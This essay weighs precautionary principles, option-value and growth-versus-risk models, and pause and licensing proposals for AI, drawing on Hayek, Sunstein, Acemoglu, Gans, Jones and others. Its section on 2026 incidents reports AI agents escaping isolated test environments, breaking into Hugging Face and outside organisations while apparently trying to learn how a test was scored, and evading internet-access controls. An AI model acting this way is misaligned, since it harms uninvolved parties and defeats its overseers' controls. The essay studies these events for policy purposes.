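If each round carries a one in ten thousand chance of ruin, a single round looks harmless, but after ten thousand rounds the chance of ruin is about 63%, and it approaches certainty with more rounds. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it. That conclusion is hasty, because the risk needn't stay the same from round to round. If the first model carried a risk of $p$, and developers got better at safety so that each new model carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk could never exceed $2p$, however many they released. The formula is a good argument against repeating a gamble without learning from it.

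They also argue that ruin lasts forever and so does infinite harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh however small the probability. But the same argument applies to halting AI, which might lead to a war over who is cheating, or leave us without the means to stop a pandemic that kills everyone. Both outcomes are very unlikely, but if any probability above zero is enough, halting and continuing both carry infinite expected harm, and Sunstein's paralysis returns. To escape it, one has to say which risks are too far-fetched to count. They do this for natural hazards by pointing out that life has survived three billion years of them. There is no similar record for a war over an AI treaty, so somebody would have to judge how likely it is.

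Taleb and colleagues' argument about scepticism is more interesting for anyone who starts from Hayek. They argue that the less we trust our models of the future, the more careful we should be when ruin is possible. If a policy's likely results follow a bell curve whose average is three standard deviations above the point of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 0.13%. If we become less sure and the standard deviation doubles while the average stays the same, the chance rises to about 6.7%, some fifty times higher. Someone who answers a warning about AI with "your models are unreliable" may therefore be giving a reason for more worry.

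The calculation has to assume that good outcomes can't make up for ruin, because doubling the spread also makes very good outcomes more likely. It also assumes a bell curve with a known centre, which is far more than anyone can know under radical uncertainty. Still, it shows that distrust of forecasts doesn't by itself justify calm.

Sunstein remarks that genetically modified crops and nuclear power, which supporters of worst-case reasoning have often used as examples, now look "badly out of date". People have eaten the crops for decades without the feared disaster. Taleb and colleagues had already dismissed this kind of reply as the logic of Russian roulette, where surviving the last round doesn't make the gun safe. They are right that a few years without disaster prove little about a rare catastrophe. But if no amount of safe experience can count, their principle can't be used to separate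 dangerous technologies from harmless ones, and deciding where to apply it depends on a theory of how the harm would spread. For AI, such a theory is easy to give for an engineered virus but hard to give for most other products.

### Worst-case rules for AI

Legal writers have begun to apply these ideas to AI. Matthew Tokson, a law professor writing for Lawfare, calls AI a prime example of a technology that needs a precautionary, maximin approach. He argues that if rules would reduce a meaningful risk of catastrophe, governments should adopt them without waiting for numerical estimates of the costs and benefits.

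*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and looks for an obligation in international law. It borrows from Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, who argued in a dispute over French nuclear tests that whoever threatens irreversible damage should carry the burden of proof, because that party usually has most of the information. AI developers usually do too. But the paper also proposes that no AI product should go on sale until people fully understand its possible harms. If Hayek was right about complex phenomena, nobody will ever understand the effects of a widely used AI product that well, so the rule would in effect be a permanent ban. The paper mentions a weaker reading, on which the precautionary principle permits governments to restrict AI under uncertainty but doesn't require them to. That reading is much easier to accept, though it doesn't settle when governments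 should impose restrictions.

Sunstein has tried to say when to use maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule reasonable under three conditions: we have no reliable probabilities, we care little about gains above what the safe choice guarantees, and the other choices could have intolerable outcomes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions. He illustrated it with a choice between an option that brings you either $100 or a bullet and one that brings you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, almost anyone would take the second. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, or people could use the principle to ban anything.

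AI meets two of Rawls's conditions fairly well, at least for the few models that might contribute to a catastrophe. It fails the condition that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, since both Andreessen and the people who fear AI expect it to cure diseases and make many people rich. Gardiner's example would be closer to the case of AI if the first option offered a cure for your child's cancer instead of $100, and many parents would then want to know much more about the odds of the bullet.

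Sunstein asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much we lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer these questions roughly even when they can't give probabilities. He also warns that a society with dozens of potential catastrophes to prevent could bankrupt itself on the first few and have nothing left for dangers that are nearly certain. Still, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe when it would be unwise to wait and learn, and he includes AI among his examples. He writes, "And if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it." This is a judgement about which mistake is easier to bear, and he doesn't claim that it follows from decision theory.

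Others start from the same uncertainty and want less regulation. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that rules for managing known risks can't prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen. She expects some harm as society learns what the systems do, and prefers rules for particular uses to general rules for AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that estimating the probability of disaster from very advanced AI is "not meaningful" because there are no past data. They also reject the precautionary principle.

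Howell and Tokson agree that nobody can quantify the risks, but they disagree about what the harms would be like. If society can study and repair most of them after they happen, Howell's approach is sensible, and a general licensing scheme would mostly get in the way. Tokson is concerned with a harm that nobody would survive to learn from, and he assumes that regulation can make it less likely. Ignorance about the future doesn't support either position. Both depend on how bad the worst case is and whether rules can prevent it, and evidence can inform those judgments without a forecast of the whole future of AI.

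## Does the value of learning favour speed or delay?

Maximin, minimax regret and the other decision rules treat ignorance as fixed, so a government using them consults its payoff table once and chooses. In practice people learn as they go, and they have some choice about how. They can use AI and see what happens, or hold back while researchers study it. Hayek made a strong case for trial and error, but it applies only to mistakes that people survive and can learn from.

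### Room for accidents

Hayek based his case for freedom in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) on human ignorance. In *The Case for Freedom* (1960), from the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market group, he argued that there would be little case for liberty if some people were omniscient, because they could tell everyone else what to do and things would go better. Since nobody is omniscient, nobody can know in advance which person or experiment will matter. A society that lets many people try many things leaves room for discoveries that no planner would have looked for.

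Hayek wrote that civilisation depends on "a maximum of opportunity for accidents to happen", in a passage reprinted by Econlib (2017). By accidents he mostly meant lucky meetings between people with some skill and circumstances in which it is useful. But his endnote quotes the physicist J. A. Wheeler's remark that "our whole problem is to make the mistakes as fast as possible", which closely fits the accelerationist view.

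Verdon makes a similar point about competing firms. It is a much better argument for boldness than his or Andreessen's forecasts because it doesn't require anyone to know where AI is heading. It even allows for most of the trials to fail, so the symmetry argument doesn't apply to it.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, turned this idea into a rule for new technology. His *Permissionless Innovation* opens with a quotation from *The Constitution of Liberty* and argues that the main dispute in technology policy is over "the permission question", which is whether inventors must get officials' approval before releasing something new. He thinks they generally shouldn't have to. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he complains that the precautionary principle treats an invention as "guilty until proven innocent". An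 article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, applies the rule to AI, so that developers could go ahead mostly unhampered and harms would be dealt with afterwards through remedies such as compensation.

Like Sunstein, Thierer's supporters point out that forbidding experiments harms people. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who wrote in 1988 that people who must know every outcome before they act can't do anything. He added that existing dangers keep hurting people if nobody may test ways to reduce them. The magazine suggests that AI could bring safer cars and new drugs.

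Few of these writers oppose all regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article that cites Thierer, accepts that legislating early is sometimes sensible but argues that legislators usually do it without enough justification. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer says that the case for precaution is stronger when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". He cites nuclear power as an industry that precaution nearly destroyed.

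That exception is too narrow. People hardly need a special principle to avoid harms that are highly probable and immediate. The hard cases are irreversible, catastrophic harms with perhaps a 1% chance of happening, or an unknown chance. Thierer's list leaves these to trial and error, even though trial and error handles them worst.

### Mistakes that teach

Suppose a baker tries a new recipe and the bread is awful. The loss falls on her and a few disappointed customers, and she knows by lunchtime because the loaves are still on the shelf. The next day she goes back to the old recipe. Other bakers may learn from her failure without sharing the loss. Hayek's argument for experiment works well here because the error stayed local, she noticed it, and she could undo it.

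Leaded petrol did not meet these conditions well. Oil companies began selling it in the 1920s, and governments only started to phase it out in the 1970s. Drivers had no way to notice the harm, since their engines ran better and the lead went into other people's lungs, including those of children. Half a century of separate choices by millions of people produced almost no information about the damage. Scientists had to discover it by measuring lead in the environment and in people's blood.

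Most AI products are more like the bread. A company that buys a poor transcription program will probably see the errors and cancel. The conditions are harder to meet when a product changes habits. Acemoglu and the economist Todd Lensman suggest that once language models are widely used in secondary schools, it may be impossible to get rid of them even if they turn out to harm learning. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. And if a model helped somebody release an engineered virus, noticing the mistake would help little because the harm would be neither local nor reversible.

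### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers decisions such as whether to develop wild land before anyone knows how valuable the wilderness will prove to be. Development can wait, but it would destroy the wilderness permanently, so the possibility of learning more gives preservation an extra value. Economists call this quasi-option value, or just option value, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year.

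An invented example shows how this works for AI. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI is safe. If it is safe, full adoption yields 10 in each of two periods. If it is unsafe, AI yields nothing, and full adoption causes a single irreversible loss of 50. People value both periods equally. In a trial, a tenth of the economy adopts AI in the first period, which reveals by the end of that period whether AI is safe.

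| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully now | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 | 6 |
| Wait one period, if the truth emerges meanwhile | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
| Wait one period, if only use reveals the truth | Adopting late would be worth −2, so nobody adopts | 0 |
| One-tenth trial, if the harm shrinks in proportion | 0.8 × (1 + 10) − 0.2 × 5 | 7.8 |
| One-tenth trial, if the harm doesn't shrink | 0.8 × (1 + 10) − 0.2 × 50 | −1.2 |

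Waiting gives up 10 if AI is safe and avoids a loss of 50 if it isn't. If $p$ is the probability that AI is harmful, and the truth emerges in the meantime, waiting is better than adopting now when

$$50p > 10(1 - p)$$

This holds only if $p$ is greater than one in six, so someone who thought the danger was 15% should adopt at once, even though the possible loss is irreversible and waiting would reveal everything. The option value of waiting is a reason to delay, but other reasons can outweigh it.

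Waiting is also worth less if study might miss a real danger. Suppose that a year of study would expose a real danger with probability $\lambda$. As long as $\lambda$ is above 20%, people will adopt if the study finds nothing, and waiting is worth $10\lambda - 2$. Waiting beats adopting now only if $\lambda$ is above 80%. So someone who wants to delay AI to study it should be able to say what the researchers will do and why that would probably expose a danger if there is one.

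The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more as the three conditions for option value. People who argue for delay usually stress the first two. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. If people learn about a technology only by using it, Arrow and Fisher's result needn't hold, as the zero in the table shows.

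The last row describes something like an engineered virus, where one user can do as much damage as many. A trial then carries the whole risk for a small part of the first period's gain. Full adoption, worth 6, is much better, so an accelerationist can fairly say that a cautious-looking trial may be the worst plan. But the case for full adoption depends on the loss being only 50. If the loss is 100, full adoption is worth −4 and the trial −11.2, and it is better not to use the technology unless waiting reveals something.

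### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Economists have built larger models of the same choice for AI, and their advice depends heavily on how they think people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy of many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have a disastrous side, and the more capable it is by then, the worse the damage. Some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Society learns only from the passage of time. If the initial probability that there is a disaster in store is $\mu_0$, and a disaster in store arrives at rate $\lambda$ a year, then after $t$ quiet years the probability is

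$$\mu(t) = \frac{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t}}{1 - \mu_0 + \mu_0 e^{-\lambda t}}$$

In their numerical example, $\mu_0$ is 20% and the average wait for a disaster is 20 years. Twenty years without a disaster reduce this probability to about 8%, and forty reduce it to about 3%. They find that society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage and accelerating later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

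If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement slows adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities, and when future gains are growing fast, little is lost in comparison by waiting a few years. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead, so the result gives no reason to delay transcription software, for example.

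They also find that companies adopt too quickly, and sometimes in the wrong order, because they ignore the part of the damage that falls on others. AI that spreads disinformation might be very profitable for a social media company, which would then be among the first to adopt it. One remedy is a rule that lets sectors with low potential damage adopt when they choose and makes the rest wait.

The 40 years is not a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling a median estimate of extinction risk from a survey of AI experts, and they acknowledge huge uncertainty about the right numbers. The technology in their model improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, whereas AI companies pay for part of their research with money from customers. They also assume that people can learn about the danger without using the technology, which a follower of Hayek would dispute.

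Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes it. He calls their assumption "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing, where the chance of discovering a real harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but may also do 30 of damage in each. If adoption taught nothing, it would be worthwhile only if the probability of damage was below a third. If full adoption in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and people can stop in time for the second, adoption is worthwhile at any probability below a half. Adopting AI to find out whether it is harmful might therefore be right even for someone who expects it to do more harm than good.

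Gans also works through the other combinations, comparing each with a world in which nobody can learn. In the table, an optimist is someone whose current beliefs favour adoption, and a pessimist is someone whose current beliefs don't.

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Learning speeds up adoption | It slows an optimist and may speed up a pessimist |
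| In the lab | Learning makes no difference | It slows an optimist and makes no difference to a pessimist |

Only the top left cell clearly supports the accelerationists, and only if people can notice the harm and undo it, which are two of the conditions that the baker met. Gans also assumes that damage is proportional to adoption, so his model covers job losses and misinformation much better than it covers viruses. He says the harms he has in mind resemble those people feared from the internet.

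Under his learning rule, small trials can be of little use. In the invented example where full adoption is worth 6, a one-tenth trial would miss a real danger nine times out of ten, so a good result wouldn't justify going further. It would be best to stay at one tenth, which would make the whole plan worth only 0.6. The best first step would be to adopt 90% at once, which is worth 6.1, barely more than full adoption. The usefulness of small trials therefore depends on how much they reveal. A laboratory can find out with a few computers whether a model is good at hacking, but not what happens to a generation of pupils who have never written an essay unaided.

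Gans accepts that laboratory testing works well for products such as drugs and building materials, which behave in use much as they do in tests. It is less informative about AI in schools or on social media, where the effects depend on how people respond. He also wants governments to fund types of AI that are currently out of favour, so that there is an alternative if the dominant type proves harmful. This suggestion is very Hayekian, because if every company builds the same sort of system, there are fewer distinct experiments than companies.

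### A speed limit

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model people learning about a technology both as it grows and as time passes while its size stays the same. Some side effects appear only after many people have used a technology for a long time. In the model, the technology can't shrink once it has grown, and the company that controls it is more willing to take risks than society is, perhaps because it keeps the profits while others bear some of the losses.

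They prove that the regulator should cap how far the technology may grow in each period and move the cap as information comes in. This gives the best guaranteed result whatever extra information the company has and however much it likes risk. If a company that likes risk chooses to stay below the cap, it must have seen something worrying or expect to learn something important, so the regulator can safely let it do so. The rule uses what the company knows without requiring the company to reveal it, much as prices do.

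But the regulator in the model knows a great deal about AI. It sets the cap by working out what it would do if it controlled the technology itself, which requires a probability that the technology is good and a figure for how much good or harm it would do at every size. The proof allows for the regulator's ignorance about companies but not about AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should decide.

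Koh and Sanguanmoo also discuss the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In hindsight, they call it premature because later systems have caused no significant harm and have taught people a lot. That is a reasonable reading of three years of evidence, but Taleb's point about Russian roulette applies here too. In the invented example, people who adopt at once are pleased with their decision four times out of five, even though waiting was worth more. Their remark also dates from 2 June 2026, about six weeks before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

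Delay may give people time to make AI safer, as well as to find out whether it is safe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows how much this depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. In his main scenario, a company that puts all its computing power into safety research halves the risk about every three months. It would need nearly six halvings, or about 17 months, to bring its final model within a limit of roughly 1% risk a month. If the research were half as productive, it would need almost three years. Gan bases the scenario on forecasters' judgements, so the figures illustrate how these quantities are related and aren't estimates.

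Gan also distinguishes the risk of having a powerful model in use, which accumulates every month, from the risk of each step to a stronger one. A pause suspends only the risk of further steps. A company that pauses without doing any safety research is therefore exposed to its current model for longer and still faces the same steps afterwards.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Acemoglu, Lensman and Gans count harm in the same units as output. Extinction is different, because nobody is left to enjoy the growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for getting rich. *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), explains his result in plain terms.

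A simplified version of the calculation takes a few lines. Suppose that while people use AI their consumption grows at a rate $g$ a year, and that each year carries a risk $m$ of extinction. They can stop after $T$ years and keep what they have gained. Suppose also that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing, however rich they already are (economists call this log utility). If $v$ measures how much they value being alive at today's standard of living, they should choose $T$ to make

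$$e^{-mT}\,(v + gT)$$

as large as possible, which gives

$$T = \frac{1}{m} - \frac{v}{g}$$

With growth of 10% a year, a risk of 1% a year and $v$ equal to 6, people should use AI for 40 years. They would have a one-in-three chance of dying in that time, but if they survived they would be about 55 times richer. Jones was surprised that people with these preferences would accept such odds. If the yearly risk is 2%, the formula gives a negative number of years, so they should never start.

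Raising the risk from 1% to 2% changes the answer in Jones's model from forty years to none, and nobody can tell those two risks apart. The result also depends on how much being 55 times richer is worth. If wellbeing levels off as people get rich, most of the gain disappears while the risk stays the same, so people should accept far less risk. The people in the model also never learn anything about the risk while they are taking it. The model gives them a time to stop but no reason to investigate the risk as they go, which makes it an odd guide to speed.

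Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's average income. He adds that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Someone can accept these figures and still want AI quickly, since spending on safety is different from slowing down.

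The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a bold argument for accepting risk. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The condition is ageing, and a superintelligence might prevent the deaths it causes. If someone with 40 years left could expect to live another 1,000 years if the technology went well, developing it would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing them was below 96%.

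This forecast contains a very large number, and the symmetry argument applies to its 1,000 years as much as to Andreessen's 50 billion people. Bostrom also counts only the interests of people who already exist. In a note at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that he leaves out other important factors, including what extinction would mean apart from its effect on those people.

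According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), developers should in many cases move quickly until they have the capability and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. This advice about timing is more useful than the paper's tolerance for risk. If people learn most about a system by examining it directly, developers learn more from a month of testing just before release than from a month spent years earlier thinking about machines that nobody has built. But the plan depends on developers being able to keep such a system in-house without, in effect, releasing it.

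### What the 2026 incidents taught

Events in 2026 cast doubt on that assumption. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, after escaping from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests, in some cases as early as April. The harm in both cases came from testing agents that nobody had released to the public for that work.

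The developers learned that their barriers did not fully contain the agents, and that agents would go well outside their task to get a result. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face case, thought that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. A committee would have had trouble guessing that in advance, which is a point in favour of Hayek and Wheeler. As far as anyone has reported, the damage was repairable. An accelerationist can say that developers made mistakes early, while they did little harm, and corrected them.

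But the mistakes weren't local, and the developers were slow to notice them. Hugging Face announced the intrusion several days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The companies whose systems the agents entered had to deal with the consequences, though they had never agreed to take part in a test. In Gans's model, a single planner both learns from the mistakes and bears the damage. Here the developers learned first and other people bore much of the damage, so the developers had less reason than a planner would to keep the experiment small.

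OpenAI responded by delaying its biggest run and pausing part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic suspended its outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses are evidence against the claim that nobody can ever stop for long enough to learn something. But whatever OpenAI learned in July and August wasn't enough to prevent a related failure a few weeks later. In September another of its agents got past the controls on its internet access during training, and the company announced a wider pause. Wheeler's advice to make mistakes quickly assumes that people have time to correct one mistake before they make the next.

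This partly supports both speed and delay. Developers might not have found out how very capable agents behave without running them, so a long halt would have delayed the lesson as well as the harm. But they learned it from tests, before the public could. A test with better barriers would probably have taught OpenAI most of what it learned about its agents without harming Hugging Face.

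## Does the same argument undercut the case for slowing down?

Hayek aimed his Nobel lecture mainly at economists who thought they could manage employment, but he also attacked *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a famous warning of disaster. He complained that the media had given it "enormous publicity" while staying silent about experts' criticism of it. People who want to slow AI often warn of disaster too, and they may deserve the same complaint.

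### A warning Hayek rejected

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at MIT wrote *The Limits to Growth* for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people. Their computer model linked the world's population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources. They concluded that if existing trends continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most likely result was a sudden, uncontrollable fall in population and industry.

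Hayek didn't say what was wrong with the model. In a note, he referred readers to books by the economists Wilfred Beckerman and Gottfried Haberler, and agreed with Haberler that the criticism was "devastating". Although his lecture warned against trusting experts too much, he was asking his audience to trust one set of experts over another.

A calculation about metals shows what the critics disliked. Suppose that known reserves would last $s$ years at the present rate of use, and that use grows at a rate $g$ a year. The reserves will then last

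$$T = \frac{\ln(1 + gs)}{g}$$

years. The book gave copper 36 years at a constant rate of use. With use growing at 4.6% a year, that falls to 21 years, and reserves five times as large would last only 48. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the reserves as fixed. When copper gets scarce its price rises, companies look for more of it, and customers switch to aluminium or plastic. Miners have since dug up far more copper than the world's known reserves in 1972, and known reserves are now about three times as large. In fairness, the book's authors wrote that actual supplies would depend on much more than this formula. They also ran their model with larger resources, and pollution ended the growth instead.

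Hayek's argument fits *The Limits to Growth* less well than his tone suggests. The book described a general kind of event that would follow under a stated condition, and it warned that its graphs were not exact predictions. That is a pattern prediction, and its weak point was the theory behind the pattern. Researchers at the University of Sussex found in 1973 that small, steady improvements in mining, recycling and pollution control were enough to postpone collapse in its model for a very long time. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four of the model's scenarios. One of the two that fitted best ends in collapse and the other in a much milder decline, so nobody can yet tell from the data which to expect.

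### Do forecasts of AI catastrophe share the fault?

Hayek's argument does undercut some arguments for slowing down. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* recalls a warning from Anthropic researchers that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The warning is hard to refute as a statement of what is possible, but as a forecast with a deadline it goes beyond what anyone has shown they can predict. Someone who extends a graph of AI abilities as far as extinction also repeats the copper calculation if they assume that developers, governments and the targets of attacks will keep behaving as they do now.

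In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Researchers can partly forecast how much agents' hacking will improve, but the damage also depends on how quickly defenders respond.

But people can adapt to scarcity more easily than to a sudden disaster. Copper buyers have years to respond to a rising price, but no price rises as an AI system gets closer to being able to help someone release a virus. The critics' best point against *The Limits to Growth* therefore works well against forecasts of mass unemployment, but less well against forecasts of a catastrophe that arrives in a week.

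*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the most confident forecast, arguing that everybody will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. It doesn't predict when or how this would happen. Yudkowsky has long compared the situation to playing chess against a much stronger player, where you can't predict your opponent's moves but can predict that you will lose.

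This is a pattern prediction, and Hayek's argument wouldn't count against it if the theory behind it were good enough. We can predict the result of the chess game because the rules make the players opponents and because people have lost to strong programs thousands of times. Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that a superintelligence would be an opponent. They argue that training gives developers little control over what a system ends up wanting, and that most things it might want would leave no room for people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are some evidence that developers lack control. Nobody has seen a system capable enough to test the rest, so "everyone dies" needs much more support than "this could go very badly".

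Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives three reasons why people who fear superhuman AI struggle to describe a convincing disaster. If a human can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster. And anyone who thinks of a plausible way to kill everybody is wisely reluctant to publish it. These are good reasons for the lack of detail, but they don't make the forecast more likely to be true, since someone who was wrong about the danger could give all three.

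### Caution without a forecast

Nielsen quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that nobody could predict how new technology would transform the world and that most first guesses were wrong. Von Neumann still considered the danger real, because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. He offered "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" rather than a grand plan. Hayek could have agreed with most of this.

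Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has made a similar argument about AI. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as believing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Because his claim is about what labs can do now, he doesn't need to predict a catastrophe, and a lab that had solved the problem could refute him by showing how.

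So there are two cases for caution. One rests on a forecast that AI will probably cause a disaster. The other rests only on our not knowing, together with the chance that the harm would be irreversible. Suppose that the probability of an irreversible catastrophe is $p_0$ without some policy and $p_1$ with it, that the catastrophe would do damage $D$, and that the policy costs $c$. On average the policy is worthwhile if

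$$(p_0 - p_1)\,D > c$$

People who forecast disaster claim to know that $p_0$ is high, and Hayek's argument weakens that claim just as it weakens Andreessen's promises. But people who argue from ignorance claim only that nobody has shown $p_0$ to be negligible. If $D$ is a thousand times $c$, the policy has to reduce the probability by only a tenth of a percentage point to be worthwhile. Someone with no idea whether $p_0$ is 1% or 50% might reasonably support it.

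Hayek's argument is a bigger problem for both cases when applied to $p_1$. A law acts on a complex order, and even someone who knew that $p_0$ was 50% might not know whether a pause would lower it to 40% or raise it to 60% by giving the lead to a more careless developer. A large $D$ doesn't help, because if the policy increases the risk, a larger $D$ makes the policy worse. Cautious people therefore need a reason to think that their policy would work, though they sometimes argue as though a big enough disaster justified any attempt to prevent it.

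Amodei answers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on people's choices. He says the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He is surely right that choices matter, but "very small" is itself a confident forecast. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts it without explaining why he believes it.

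### Pauses and the ability to pause

Anyone who sets a fixed pause has to know that the danger is near, how long researchers need and what rivals will do in the meantime. Amodei thinks the six-month pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He compares studying them for safety with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, he writes, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That could be true, but it is a forecast about future discoveries, which Popper thought science couldn't predict.

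His November essay includes a shorter wait that begins whenever a company trains a much more capable model. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a law that would stop companies for 60 to 90 days from using such a model to help build its successors, except in safety work. An expert agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days, and it has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident prompted the delay. Lawmakers who adopted this rule wouldn't have to guess the year AI becomes dangerous, but they would still have to guess whether 60 days is long enough to find a problem.

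Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported on 1 December 2026. To know that a permanent ban is better than a temporary one, legislators would have to know that nobody will ever learn to build such a system safely. The bill's supporters could reply that a later Congress can repeal it, but that would make the ban a pause of unknown length.

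*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks for less than an immediate slowdown. It says society "may need the option to buy time", and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. Almost 1,300 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, had signed it by the end of July.

Building such tools takes less foresight than using them, because the decision to slow down would come later, with more evidence. Some of the signatories weren't sure they would ever want a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* mentions Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than react in a panic. IFP, a Washington think tank, has since recommended that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of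 verifying an agreement.

But anyone with the option to slow every AI company in the world would have power over all of them and could use it for reasons unrelated to safety. Hayek feared this kind of coercive power, and governments would be creating it before deciding whether they needed it.

### Licences and thresholds

Officials who had to certify that each new model would do more good than harm would need to foresee what millions of people would do with it, which no one can do. They could better answer a narrower question, such as whether a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. Amodei's proposal falls between these two approaches. Government agencies or licensed companies would test models for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and national security risks, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable.

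The United States currently has nothing so strict. Infobae's *Empleados de OpenAI, Anthropic y Google piden poder frenar la inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes an order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement for federal agencies to examine certain models up to 30 days before release, and it doesn't authorise compulsory licences. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Mowshowitz says the companies have not fully kept this promise, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

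The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes governments as facing an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may adopt rules that don't work and are hard to remove. If they wait for firm evidence, the harm may come first. One way out is for lawmakers to agree now on what a developer must do if tests show that a model has a certain capability, which doesn't require predicting when that will happen.

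Two proposals of this type appeared on 30 November 2026. Amodei's law would stop developers from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei does not suggest where to set them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that all the leading companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit.

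Altman and Brockman want to measure progress by perplexity. If a model's average loss in predicting the next word is $L$, its perplexity is

$$e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. They call it their "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is exact and hard to dispute, but GPT-4's loss followed the predicted trend even though its answers on the betting test did not. A limit on perplexity may therefore come too early for one dangerous ability and too late for another. Hayek made a very similar complaint about economists' reliance on what they could measure.

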